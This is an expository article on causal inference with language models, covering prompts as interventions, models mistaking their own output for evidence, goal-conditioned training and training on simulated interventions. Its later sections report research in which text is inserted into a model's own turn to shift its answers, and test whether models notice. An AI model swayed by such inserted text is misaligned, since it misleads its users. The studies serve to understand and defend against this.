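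Sampling the consequences again after an intervention adds new randomness, so the outcome may differ by chance as well as because of the change. Bynum and Cho mostly avoid this issue by using the model's probability of an outcome as the result, instead of a single draw. In *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) reuse the original randomness. They describe sampling as adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total, which reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. They then infer which random numbers could have produced an existing text, and use the same numbers after changing the model. Other descriptions of the randomness fit the same probabilities, so the result depends on this assumption. Their interventions also act on the network, for example by editing a fact it has stored, so they show what a changed model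 would have written, not what would have happened in a changed world.

Bynum and Cho designed their method to test statistical techniques, which requires artificial data with known causal effects. The model's answers define the true effects in that data, so they only need to produce interesting data. To forecast real events with the method, the graph must be right and contain every important common cause, and the model's probability for each variable given its direct causes must match the real one. When the prompt for an outcome includes the changed variable, the model can still infer unlisted causes from that variable, just as it inferred a treaty from the halt. Bynum and Cho treat the training data as a common cause of every variable the model samples.

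In their larger experiment, Bynum and Cho used a graph of 14 variables to estimate how a tumour's level of the protein PD-L1 affects the choice of breast cancer treatment. A higher level had no average effect on the probability of one drug combination under GPT-2, but always raised that probability under Llama-3-8b, a later model from Meta. Both models used the same graph, so a correct graph does not guarantee a correct answer. When Bynum and Cho hid four of the variables, including age and medical conditions, from the statistical methods they were testing, no method estimated the effects on individuals well. They also had to write ten phrasings of each variable, because the results varied with the wording.

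### Defining a prompt as an intervention

A quicker approach is to declare that a prompt is an intervention. In *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators*, Okita (2026) tries to identify which mathematical concepts help a model solve a problem. Difficulty is a confounder, because when a problem is hard, a model is less likely to use a given concept and less likely to answer correctly. Okita therefore adds "Assume mastery of" and the concept's name to the prompt, defines this as do(c = 1), and measures the change in the share of correct answers.

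Okita argues that the procedure chooses the concept regardless of the problem's difficulty, much as a trial assigns a drug regardless of the patient's health. This is a good argument that the added sentence causes the change in accuracy. But the sentence might work by hinting at the kind of solution expected, or by prompting the model to use several related concepts. The wording also has its own effects, which is why *Compared to What?* calls interventions of this kind ill-defined.

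Okita deals with the gap by assuming a limit on it:

½ Σ_a |P_M(a | do(c = 1)) − P*(a | do(c = 1))| ≤ δ

P_M(a | do(c = 1)) is the probability that the model gives answer a when the prompt includes the sentence, and P* is what that probability would be under an ideal intervention on the concept. Okita calls the claim that the two differ by at most δ the central assumption of the method. The bound δ should be small if the model stores concepts separately, the concepts do not depend on each other, and the model already has the relevant knowledge. But δ can be anything from 0 to 1, and Okita does not measure it, so the formula does not show that the error is small.

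The main evidence comes from 67 hard problems. For each one, Okita tested about eight concepts with ten answers apiece and ranked them. The top concept raised the share of correct answers by 0.219 on average, against 0.039 for a concept from an unrelated area of mathematics. This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the prompt acts on specific concepts, because the top score appears to come from the same ten answers that decided the ranking. If none of the concepts had any effect and the model solved a problem 30% of the time, the best of eight scores would still beat 30% by about 21 percentage points on average, by luck. The unrelated concept had no such advantage, because Okita did not pick it for its high score. A fairer test would score the top concept again on new answers.

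Okita lists further checks that remain to be done, such as trying other wordings and telling the model to assume mastery of every candidate concept at once. The full system raised accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 35.8% to 69.7%, but it used more than 110 model calls on each hard problem, against 8 for the baseline. Okita acknowledges that a comparison with the same number of independent attempts is still needed.

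*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which tests models that process images and text, makes a similar assumption. It conditions on whether a model has completed a step of a task and treats the resulting probabilities as interventional, on the grounds that only the experimenter's input can establish the state of that step. This assumption is reasonable for questions about how a model responds to its input, which the experimenter controls, but it would not justify treating a prompt about halted factories as an intervention on the factories.

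### Whether the model uses the probabilities it states

The adjustment procedure combines numbers from separate prompts, so it assumes that the probabilities a model states also govern its other answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they asked a model for probability judgements and for 13 decisions that depended on the same unknown fact. They then checked whether a single underlying probability could account for all the responses.

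For the most capable models, the answer to one direct question about the probability provided over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses together. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide. Weak models also changed their decisions when given the same choice as a bet instead of a probability threshold, while the strongest models hardly did.

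A single answer can still be unrepresentative. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A user who needs a weight for the adjustment formula should therefore ask for it in several conversations and average the replies.

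Bynum and Cho's method relies on the probabilities that a model gives to words, which are distinct from the probabilities it states. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that the models it tested favoured heads even when the prompt gave the coin's true bias. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a market was rising, falling or in crisis. Its word probabilities were almost entirely on a falling market, while a reference calculation favoured a rising one. Both results involve older or smaller models. As a precaution, if the user knows the probabilities of a background variable's values, the program can draw the value with a random-number generator instead of the model.

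Users can check their numbers by asking the model directly how likely normal publishing is after a halt and comparing the reply with the probability implied by the separate answers. In the treaty example, both should be 0.50. A mismatch means the model's probabilities are inconsistent, but the list of causes can be incomplete even when the two numbers agree. A user who had listed only the crisis would also get 0.50 both ways, because the answers about years without a crisis already include the treaty's effect.

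Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and some errors change the interventional answer more than others. If the treaty's true probability were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the answer would fall only from 0.87 to 0.86. But a ten-point error in the forecast for a halt in an ordinary year would move it by more than nine points, because that forecast has the largest weight in the formula. It also has the least evidence behind it, since the factories hardly ever halt in an ordinary year.

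## Models that take their own output as evidence

Asking for each number in a fresh conversation keeps one answer from influencing the next. Within a single reply, earlier words do influence later ones, because a language model adds each token it draws to the text and predicts the next token from the result. It treats the words it has just written as evidence about their author and the world, as it would the words of any other document. This can cause self-delusion, in which a model takes its own earlier output as evidence about facts that had no influence on that output.

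### A statistician's simulated data

The problem is older than large language models. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) imagine a statistician studying a series of measurements that depend on an unknown parameter. She observes the first value, updates her beliefs about the parameter, and draws a simulated second value from the updated model. She would not update on the simulated value, because it came from her own beliefs and contains no new information about the parameter.

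Suppose the source of the series now waits for her simulated value and produces a third value that depends on it. The third value is real evidence, and to interpret it she has to know which second value the source received. But if she enters all three values into Bayes' rule in the usual way, she also treats the second value as evidence about the parameter, as if the source had produced it. To get the right answer she has to use the second value only to interpret the third, which amounts to treating the simulated value as an intervention.

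Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule applies this principle to a machine that has a set of expert policies, each suited to a different environment, and a probability for each policy. At every step the machine picks a policy at random according to these probabilities and takes that policy's action. It updates the probabilities on the environment's responses but not on its own choices. Under certain conditions its behaviour converges to that of the right expert. Convergence can fail when two hypotheses about the environment make identical predictions for as long as the machine follows one policy, because it can then tell them apart only by following another policy for long enough.

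### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues later reduced the problem to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew beforehand.

The model's predictions are good as long as it only observes the expert. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

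Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about the prize, so it copies the records and opens each box half the time. Suppose it opens box 1. In the records, every opening of box 1 led to a prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. If it had opened box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. The right probability is one half, since a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

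Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the chosen box and o for what it contains. The location is a confounder, because it determines both the expert's choice and the contents of the box. The two calculations for box 1 are:

P(prize | a = 1) = Σ_θ P(θ | a = 1) · P(prize | θ, a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(prize | θ, a = 1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The model's beliefs about the location after it has looked in the box differ in the same way:

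P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The do-operator removes one term, P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have opened box a if the prize were at θ. That term is informative only when the expert, not the model, chooses the box. The term for the contents, P(o | θ, a), stays, so a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having taken them. If box 1 contains a frog, the formula with P(a | θ) gives zero for both locations, because the model had already given the frog zero probability. The formula without it correctly puts the prize in box 2.

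This problem arises when a single model predicts both actions and observations. Traditional controller design avoids it by treating an action as a setting that selects a probability distribution, rather than as a random event with causes of its own. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system, so that the effects of one's own movements are not mistaken for events in the world. Some researchers think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

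### Five arms and twenty rounds

In the prize-or-frog problem, the expert never errs and the model chooses once. Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five arms to show what happens over many rounds with an imperfect expert. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. The model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best.

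These numbers are enough to work out what a single pull does to the model's beliefs. Suppose that it happens to pull arm 3.

| What the model has seen | Probability that arm 3 is best, if it conditions on its pull | Probability, if it treats the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It pulled arm 3 and won nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| It pulled arm 3 and won | 0.82 | 0.43 |

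Conditioning on a pull of arm 3 makes the arm look better even after a loss. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when another arm is, so the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six. The loss divides those odds by three, so a losing pull doubles them. A model that keeps pulling a bad arm therefore assigns it higher odds of being the best after each loss.

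Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The table counts how often the model pulled the best arm.

| Run | Conditioning, all 20 rounds | Conditioning, last 5 | Intervening, all 20 rounds | Intervening, last 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

The model that conditioned on its own pulls usually repeated an early choice, which was right in one run and wrong in two. The model that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms and favoured the best one by the end of every run. Three runs per method illustrate the effect but are too few to measure its size or frequency. In one of the conditioning runs, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although a perfect imitator should pull its favourite only about 60% of the time. Even an imitator certain of its favourite from the start would do this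 in only about one run in 2,000, so the runs may not follow the stated probabilities exactly.

### Words as actions

In a conversation, a language model's actions and observations are both words. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which a user writes the first and third words and the model writes the second. To predict the fourth word, the model has to estimate what the user knows and wants. Only the user's words are evidence about this, but a model trained on documents treats its own word as evidence too.

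They illustrate the result with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees. When asked again, it goes back to cheeseburgers, because its first answer is still in the conversation and it treats that answer as evidence about the menu.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to ordinary use. A model has to answer a question about a research paper without knowing who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". The text now contains a claim that Maxwell is the author, and the model may go on to treat that claim as true. Suppose, for illustration, that ten authors are equally likely and that people who name a paper's author in writing are right 95% of the time. A model that treats its own guess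 like a claim written by a person will then consider it 95% likely that Maxwell is the author, although the true probability is still 10%.

A model isn't always wrong to treat its own output as evidence. If it samples each token conditional on all the tokens before it, it generates each document with exactly the probability it assigns to that document. A model that calls a detective Maxwell on the first page of a novel should keep calling him Maxwell, since nothing outside the novel could make the name wrong. Treating output as evidence can be a mistake only when later text depends on a fact that exists independently of the text. Even then, the error is small if the rest of the conversation reveals the fact clearly, which Ortega and colleagues think happens in many applications.

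A model's inference about what led to the situation in a counterfactual prompt can become fixed in the same way. If a user asks about a world where chip factories have halted, the model may write in its first paragraph that a recession had begun. The recession was one of several possible backgrounds, but the model will treat it as given in the rest of its answer. The user will find a consistent story and no sign that the recession was a guess.

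Developers can spread such guesses further by adding a model's text to the next model's training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that relearning from this text will only confirm the model's biases.

### Scoring a model against the expert's choice

Deleting the unwanted term by hand requires an explicit causal model, but a neural network only maps past tokens to the next one. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method that produces the interventional answer directly.

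1. Draw a task at random, such as the location of the prize. Show it to the expert and hide it from the model.
2. Have the model give a probability to each possible action, then draw one action from those probabilities.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done at this point, and penalise the model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's choice.
4. Discard the expert's choice and carry out the model's own action.
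5. Have the model predict the result, let the environment respond, and penalise the model according to how little probability it gave to what actually happened.
6. Add the model's action and the result to the history, and repeat from step 2.

They call step 5 factual teaching, since the model learns from something that happened. Step 3 is counterfactual teaching, because the model's penalty depends on an action that the expert would have taken but nobody carried out. The training procedure must not backpropagate through the random draw of the action.

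The method works because, during these runs, the model chooses without seeing the task. Among all the runs in which it opens box 1, half have a frog in box 1. A model that still predicted a prize with certainty would receive an infinite penalty the first time it found the frog, and a prediction of one half gives the lowest average penalty. If the game allowed another try, the expert would open box 2 after the frog, so the model would learn to do the same. In general, the trained model approximates

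P(next expert action | do(past actions), past observations)

and makes the corresponding prediction for the next observation. Its own past actions count as interventions, although nobody has told it which tokens are which.

An older training method called DAgger also asks an expert what they would do in situations that a student has reached. It was designed for a different problem, in which a student's small errors lead it into situations absent from the expert's records. That problem shrinks as the student improves, but when the expert has information the student can't see, the student needs the expert's corrections no matter how well it predicts the records.

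### Two forms of every token

Training determines how the model treats each token, depending on who produced it. The model therefore needs to treat a word the user typed differently from the same word it sampled itself, and Ortega and colleagues recommend regarding the two as different symbols, one observed and one set. The number of possible histories then grows quickly. Three tokens that can each take two values have 2³ = 8 possible histories, but 4³ = 64 if each value has an observed and a set form.

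In a game, the player's moves and the environment's moves are known in advance, but in a conversation either side may produce any word. The model therefore has to learn every token in both forms, using factual teaching for the user's words and counterfactual teaching for its own. Chat systems mark where each speaker's turn begins, which lets a model distinguish the two forms, but the markers alone do not teach it to draw different conclusions from the user's words and its own.

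### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

Ordinary documents contain only the factual half of this training. Suppose a developer has thousands of records of the expert opening boxes but can no longer consult the expert. In one record, the expert opened box 1 and found the prize. If the model draws box 2 instead, the run cannot continue, because the record does not show what was in box 2.

Switching to a record in which the expert opened box 2 would not help the developer, because the expert opened box 2 only when the prize was there. Every record ends with a prize, so adding more records would never provide an example of a frog. Ortega and colleagues stress that the difficulty would remain even if the data included every possible sequence, because the hidden task determined which sequences occurred. They regarded learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem that requires assumptions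 about the hidden information. The difficulty would not arise with records of actions that somebody chose at random.

Douglas and colleagues describe a remedy that needs no expert. They consider a trader who knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model that sees only the trades and the profits will predict a profit from any trade it makes. If developers let the model trade and then train it further on the results, the new data will include losses, and the model's predictions will improve. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eliminates self-delusion, and their experiments on simple games confirm that it reduces the problem in small networks.

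The warning about training a model on its own text applies when the environment has not responded to that text. A record of a model's trades and the resulting gains and losses contains information that the model lacked, but its unsupported claims about who wrote a paper contain none. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the training that turns base models into assistants may help partly by reducing self-delusion, because it uses the models' own replies together with people's reactions to them. They did not test this on language models, and human ratings will correct a false guess only if the raters notice it.

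### Asking for a good result

Users often try to get better work from a predictor by stating that the result was good. A popular machine learning method does this explicitly. Developers train a model on records of many runs, each with its final score at the front, and then ask it to continue a run labeled with a score of 100. The model predicts what somebody who got that score would do next.

The score can be evidence about things in the run that the user cannot bring about. Ortega and colleagues point out that stating the goal is itself an action, and that a model that conditions on it gets false information about the hidden task. If a user asks for a run that ended with the prize, the model can open either box, and it will then infer from the stated result that the prize is inside the one it opened.

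Luck causes the same error even when nothing about the task is hidden. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game with three actions, which players in the training data chose equally often. The first action always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 in half of all plays but loses 2.5 on average, so its bad outcomes must lose about 6. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1.

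Asked for a run that scored 1, the model considers only the runs in which that happened. Two thirds of these used the safe action and one third used the gamble, because the gamble's losing runs have dropped out. The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average result is

⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17

More training data would not help, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the records. Most standard tests of the time hid the weakness because they involved little or no chance.

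Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a stated goal only if the goal contains no information about chance events. In their notation, s is the next state of the environment, h the history so far and z the goal:

P(s | h) = P(s | h, z)

If knowing that the run succeeded changes the probability of what the environment does next, the goal depends partly on luck. ESPER addresses this by first grouping runs so that the group label doesn't help predict the environment's random events. It then replaces each run's score with its group's average, so that a lucky gamble has the same label as an unlucky one, and trains a model to act given that average.

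They tested the remedy on three games, where the best possible average score was 1.0. CQL is a strong competing method that estimates how valuable each action is.

| Game | Given the run's own score | Given the group's average score | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

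Each figure is an average over three training runs. In the gambling game, results for the model given individual scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.24) but never came close to the safe action's payoff.

The same selection probably affects prompts. Most portfolios that tripled in a year held a few risky shares, so a prompt that asks for such a portfolio will tend to get risky shares. By analogy with ESPER, a user might instead ask for the portfolio of an adviser whose many clients have done well on average over twenty years, because that average depends less on luck.

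A model can also be too cautious because it predicts its later moves as if a player from the training data would make them. Douglas and colleagues show this with a three-round game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other run loses. The players in the training data choose at random, so only a quarter of those who open with a diamond win.

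Two thirds of the winning runs therefore open with a heart, and a model asked for a winning run also does so two thirds of the time. Yet the model would always win after opening with a diamond, because it would follow the winning runs and choose two more diamonds. Its opening reflects how well random players do after a diamond. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

Retraining on the model's own games fixes this too. Applying their definition repeatedly gives the following figures.

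| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the training data | 50% | 38% |
| Model asked for a winning run | 33% | 67% |
| After retraining on its own games | 50% | 75% |
| After retraining again | 67% | 83% |
| After a further retraining | 80% | 90% |

The odds of opening with a diamond double each time, so the model approaches perfect play. The most probable way to win is also the best way to play because the game can only be won or lost. When payoffs vary, a user can ask for a payoff that only a gamble can produce. Every run that reaches that payoff will be a gamble, so the model will then learn only from gambles.

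### How models use their own earlier replies

Researchers described these problems in theory before anyone measured them in conversations with language models. Several studies from 2026 changed the text in a model's earlier turns and observed what the model did next.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks such as coding and arithmetic in instalments, so the models had to reply before they had all the details. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This raised the final score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations.

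Shorter conversations may be easier to follow, so the researchers repeated the test on 264 conversations with placeholders as long as the original replies. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 with the short placeholder, so length explains almost none of the effect in these conversations. The model's own replies were doing some harm, which fits the idea that it had guessed missing details early on and later relied on those guesses.

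Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, although replacing the reply made no difference at 57.6% of the tested positions. The 63.7% figure probably overstates the harm done by the original replies, because they chose conversations in which the model had done worse than with full instructions, then tried about six replacements in each. Some improvements could come from the extra attempts alone.

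Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared full conversation histories with shortened ones for four models, including GPT-5.2. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, another model often judged the new answers to be as good as or better than those given with the full history. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of arranging data and later asked to switch to another. The model copied a setting from its old code that was wrong for the new method, but got the setting right when it couldn't see the old code.

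Earlier replies also contain useful work, and deleting the whole history made the answers much worse. Huang and colleagues mostly used replies that other models had written and that were already in their conversation datasets, so their main results concern text placed in a model's turn, whoever wrote it. They also fed each model its own replies and found that dropping them often did no harm.

Armstrong (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Written Once, Read Differently*, varying only one word. The experiment tested 22 openly available models on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's own turn, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured how the model's answer to the second question changed. Because Armstrong chose the first answer, it contained no information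 about chess.

The inserted word shifted later answers in all 22 models, mostly through a single direction in each model's internal states. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. However, pushing the internal states along this direction had the reverse of its usual effect on 0–21% of questions in three base models, 14–49% in their post-trained versions, and 96% in one further post-trained model.

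Some of this influence may be reasonable. In the main version of the experiment, the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey. People who think chess is a sport probably do hold different views on other questions about chess, so an imagined respondent's first answer is evidence about the second. Armstrong also tested a version in which the model answered as an assistant, where this justification is weaker. Neither version asked about facts that the model could get right or wrong by trusting an inserted answer, so the experiment shows that inserted answers influence later ones, but not how often this leads to a false belief.

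### Recognising inserted text

To treat its own words as interventions, a model must be able to tell them from other people's. Base models show little sign of this ability. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Post-trained models had entropy three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. The base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, however, handled its post-trained version's replies much like those of other models.

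The difference appeared during post-training. In a family of models whose developers released every stage, the base model did not show it. Training on example answers produced it only in the assistant's turn, and later stages extended it to text elsewhere. Models with about 2 billion parameters hardly showed the effect, and those with about 70 billion showed it most. G. and Lindsey note that their models were well behind the most capable ones of the time, and that they did not test tasks in which a model's own words alternate with documents and tool results.

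Lower entropy does not show that a model discounts its own output as evidence, because a model that had drawn a false conclusion about a paper's author from that output would also be very confident about what to write next. These measurements show that post-trained models respond differently to their own text, which Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires, but not that the models draw the right conclusions about the world from it.

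Some models can also detect whether they wrote the words in their turn. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and discuss it, but began its answer for it with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model reported that somebody had inserted the opening. G. and Lindsey then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a prompt that had asked about haggis, and it stopped reporting the insertion. The model seems to compare the words with the answer it was going to give.

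*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar by altering a model's internal states. When the researchers put an unrelated word into the model's reply, it usually called the word an accident. When they also added the word's concept to the model's internal states from before the reply, it claimed to have meant the word. Those earlier states resemble the brain's copy of a motor command, which lets people compare what happened with what they intended. The experiment also shows that the comparison can go wrong if somebody alters the stored intention.

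Even stronger models do not reliably recognize inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for simple preferences, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared, and never disowned its own text. More detailed questioning raised the rate to 95% for text inserted into its reasoning.

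Claude Opus 4.5 also often rejected an inserted answer without saying that it was foreign. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference without reporting the insertion in 28% of cases, and reported the insertion but went along with it in 4%. When the text was the start of its current answer, it resisted without reporting in 12% of cases and reported without resisting in 28%. The model's reporting depended mainly on the insertion's style, and its resistance mainly on whether the insertion clashed with its preference.

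A model can check an inserted sentence against its preferences, but it has no similar check for a guess about an unknown author or an invented cause for a factory halt. These results are therefore weak evidence about the cases where self-delusion is most likely. Models can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize their own work. On long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything that Wang and colleagues showed it, including most of its own successful solutions. In other tests, some of the models' apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, and the rate of correct answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them.

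## Training on experiments and simulated interventions

Counterfactual teaching lets a model act and penalises it for departing from what an expert would have done. A more ambitious aim is to train a predictor that can estimate P(Y | do(X)) for any X, including values nobody has tested experimentally. No amount of observational data is enough by itself to train such a predictor, because different causal models can produce exactly the same data.

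### The same records from different causes

Suppose that half of all patients with some illness take a drug, and that 80% of those who take it recover, compared with 20% of those who do not. At least three explanations are consistent with these figures.

- Drug helps: chance decides who takes the drug, and the drug raises the probability of recovery from 0.2 to 0.8.
- Drug does nothing: half of the patients have a mild form of the illness, and they are the only ones who take the drug. Mild cases recover 80% of the time and severe cases 20%, with or without it.
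- Drug harms: again only the mild cases take the drug. Without it they would all have recovered, and if the severe cases had taken it, none of them would have.

| Story | P(recovery \| do(drug)) | P(recovery \| do(no drug)) | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug helps | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Drug does nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drug harms | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

In all three, 40% of patients take the drug and recover, 10% take it and do not recover, 10% recover without it and 40% do neither. A predictor that has learned these four numbers perfectly has learned everything in the records, but it cannot tell whether the drug helps or harms. The drug's effect on the probability of recovery could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.8, because the records do not show how the untreated half would have responded to the drug or how the treated half would have done without it. For any pair of yes-or-no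 variables, this range is exactly 1 wide and includes zero.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, there is another that produces the same observational data but gives a different result for at least one intervention. Exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

The adjustment formula still works for a user who knows the causal graph and has data on every confounder, but knowledge of the graph must come from outside the observational data. Developers can build that knowledge into simulated training worlds or train models on the results of real experiments.

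### Learning from simulated worlds

In a simulation, the developer knows the right answer to every interventional question. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses these answers to train a network in four steps.

1. Draw a causal model at random, including its graph, its equations and its noise.
2. Generate a table of observational records from it.
3. Generate new individuals, note their characteristics, set each one's treatment by an independent random draw, and compute the outcome.
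4. Show the network the observational table along with one new individual's characteristics and treatment. Penalise it according to how little probability it gave to the outcome that the simulation produced.

Training repeats these steps over millions of causal models. The trained network can then predict the result of an intervention from a table of real data, without further training or a causal graph. The network is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

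The method leaves the predictor a predictor. It still minimises the log loss and still averages over latent variables, but the latent variable is now the causal model, ψ, and the outcome it has to predict comes from an intervention. With D for the observational table, t for the treatment and x for the individual's characteristics, the ideal answer is

P(y | do(t), x, D) = Σ_ψ P(ψ | x, D) · P(y | do(t), x, ψ)

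This formula also shows that the mix of simulated worlds takes the place of the missing knowledge. If the simulator had produced only the three drug stories, equally often, the network would estimate the probability of recovery under do(drug) at 0.57. More patient records would not change that figure, because all three stories predict the same records. If the drug had helped in 90% of the simulated worlds, the estimate would be 0.77. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training gives the best approximation on average over the simulated worlds, but they point out that this does not mean the network can estimate every causal effect.

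Do-PFN predicted interventional outcomes better than ordinary statistical learning methods did in tests on six kinds of causal structure, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It also beat a second network trained on the same simulated worlds but only to predict observational outcomes, so the gain came from the training target and not just from practice on many causal models. Do-PFN did about as well as methods that had been given the true causal graph.

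One of the six structures has a hidden common cause and no way to correct for it, so the exact effect cannot be inferred. For this structure, Do-PFN predicted a wide spread of outcomes, which matched how much the outcomes really varied. It still did better than the alternatives, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the shape of the data can rule out some causal models even when it cannot identify the right one. When the effect could be inferred, Do-PFN was slightly underconfident.

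The tests on real data, which used records of smartphone sales and law school students, are weaker because nobody had run the corresponding experiments. Robertson and colleagues instead compared the network's predictions with outcomes simulated from causal graphs that researchers generally accept, so the good results show that the network agrees with a conventional analysis. They say the main open question is how well the simulated worlds match real ones.

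CausalPFN, also from 2025, makes a stronger assumption. Its simulated worlds all satisfy unconfoundedness, meaning that the data record every common cause of treatment and outcome (*Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, 2026). A later comparison, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), shows how much such assumptions matter. It tested several of these networks on data where the recorded variables are enough for ordinary adjustment, and on "front-door" data. In front-door data the common cause is hidden, but the treatment works entirely through a recorded intermediate step, so a statistician can estimate the effect in two stages. The figures are errors under the study's default conditions, so lower is better.

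| Method | Common causes recorded | Front-door data |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| CausalFM, another pretrained network | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Best method designed for that kind of data | 0.143 | 0.227 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled when its assumption failed. Do-PFN, whose training worlds were more varied, did almost equally well on both kinds of data but was the worst of the four when the common causes were recorded. These results are less favorable to Do-PFN than those in its own paper. Users have to know which kind of data they have to choose the best method in the table, and that is part of the causal knowledge the networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

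All these networks read tables of numbers, and Do-PFN receives a signal that identifies the treatment column. Nobody has trained a large language model on millions of simulated worlds described in prose. That would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because someone would have to decide how often factory halts in those worlds result from an economic crisis.

### Marking where a text comes from

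A language model's training text mixes reports of experiments with much more text about events that happened without experimental intervention. If the model cannot tell the two apart, it learns a blend of the patterns in both.

In the story where the drug does nothing, 80% of those who take it in ordinary life recover, but only 50% would in a trial that assigned it by lottery. Suppose that one record in ten comes from such a trial, where half the patients get the drug. A model trained on unmarked records will predict recovery with probability

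0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

Adding more trials moves this figure toward 0.5, but it would reach 0.5 only if all the records came from trials. If each record carries a mark, M, for its source, the model can learn both numbers separately:

P(recovery | drug, M = ordinary) = 0.8

P(recovery | drug, M = trial) = 0.5

The second number equals P(recovery | do(drug)), so a user who wants the interventional answer can include the trial mark in the prompt. This works for the same reason as unblinding, except that the model has learned what the mark implies from reliable examples.

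The date and web address labels that Hubinger and colleagues discuss could partly indicate how a condition came about. A developer's software would attach them when it collects a document, so an author could not fake them as easily as a headline. But a web address identifies a publisher, and a medical journal publishes both trials and studies of ordinary patient records. A date helps establish which of two events came first, which rules out some causal directions but not a common cause. A label recording how the condition came about would be more useful than either, but somebody would have to read and classify the documents to create it.

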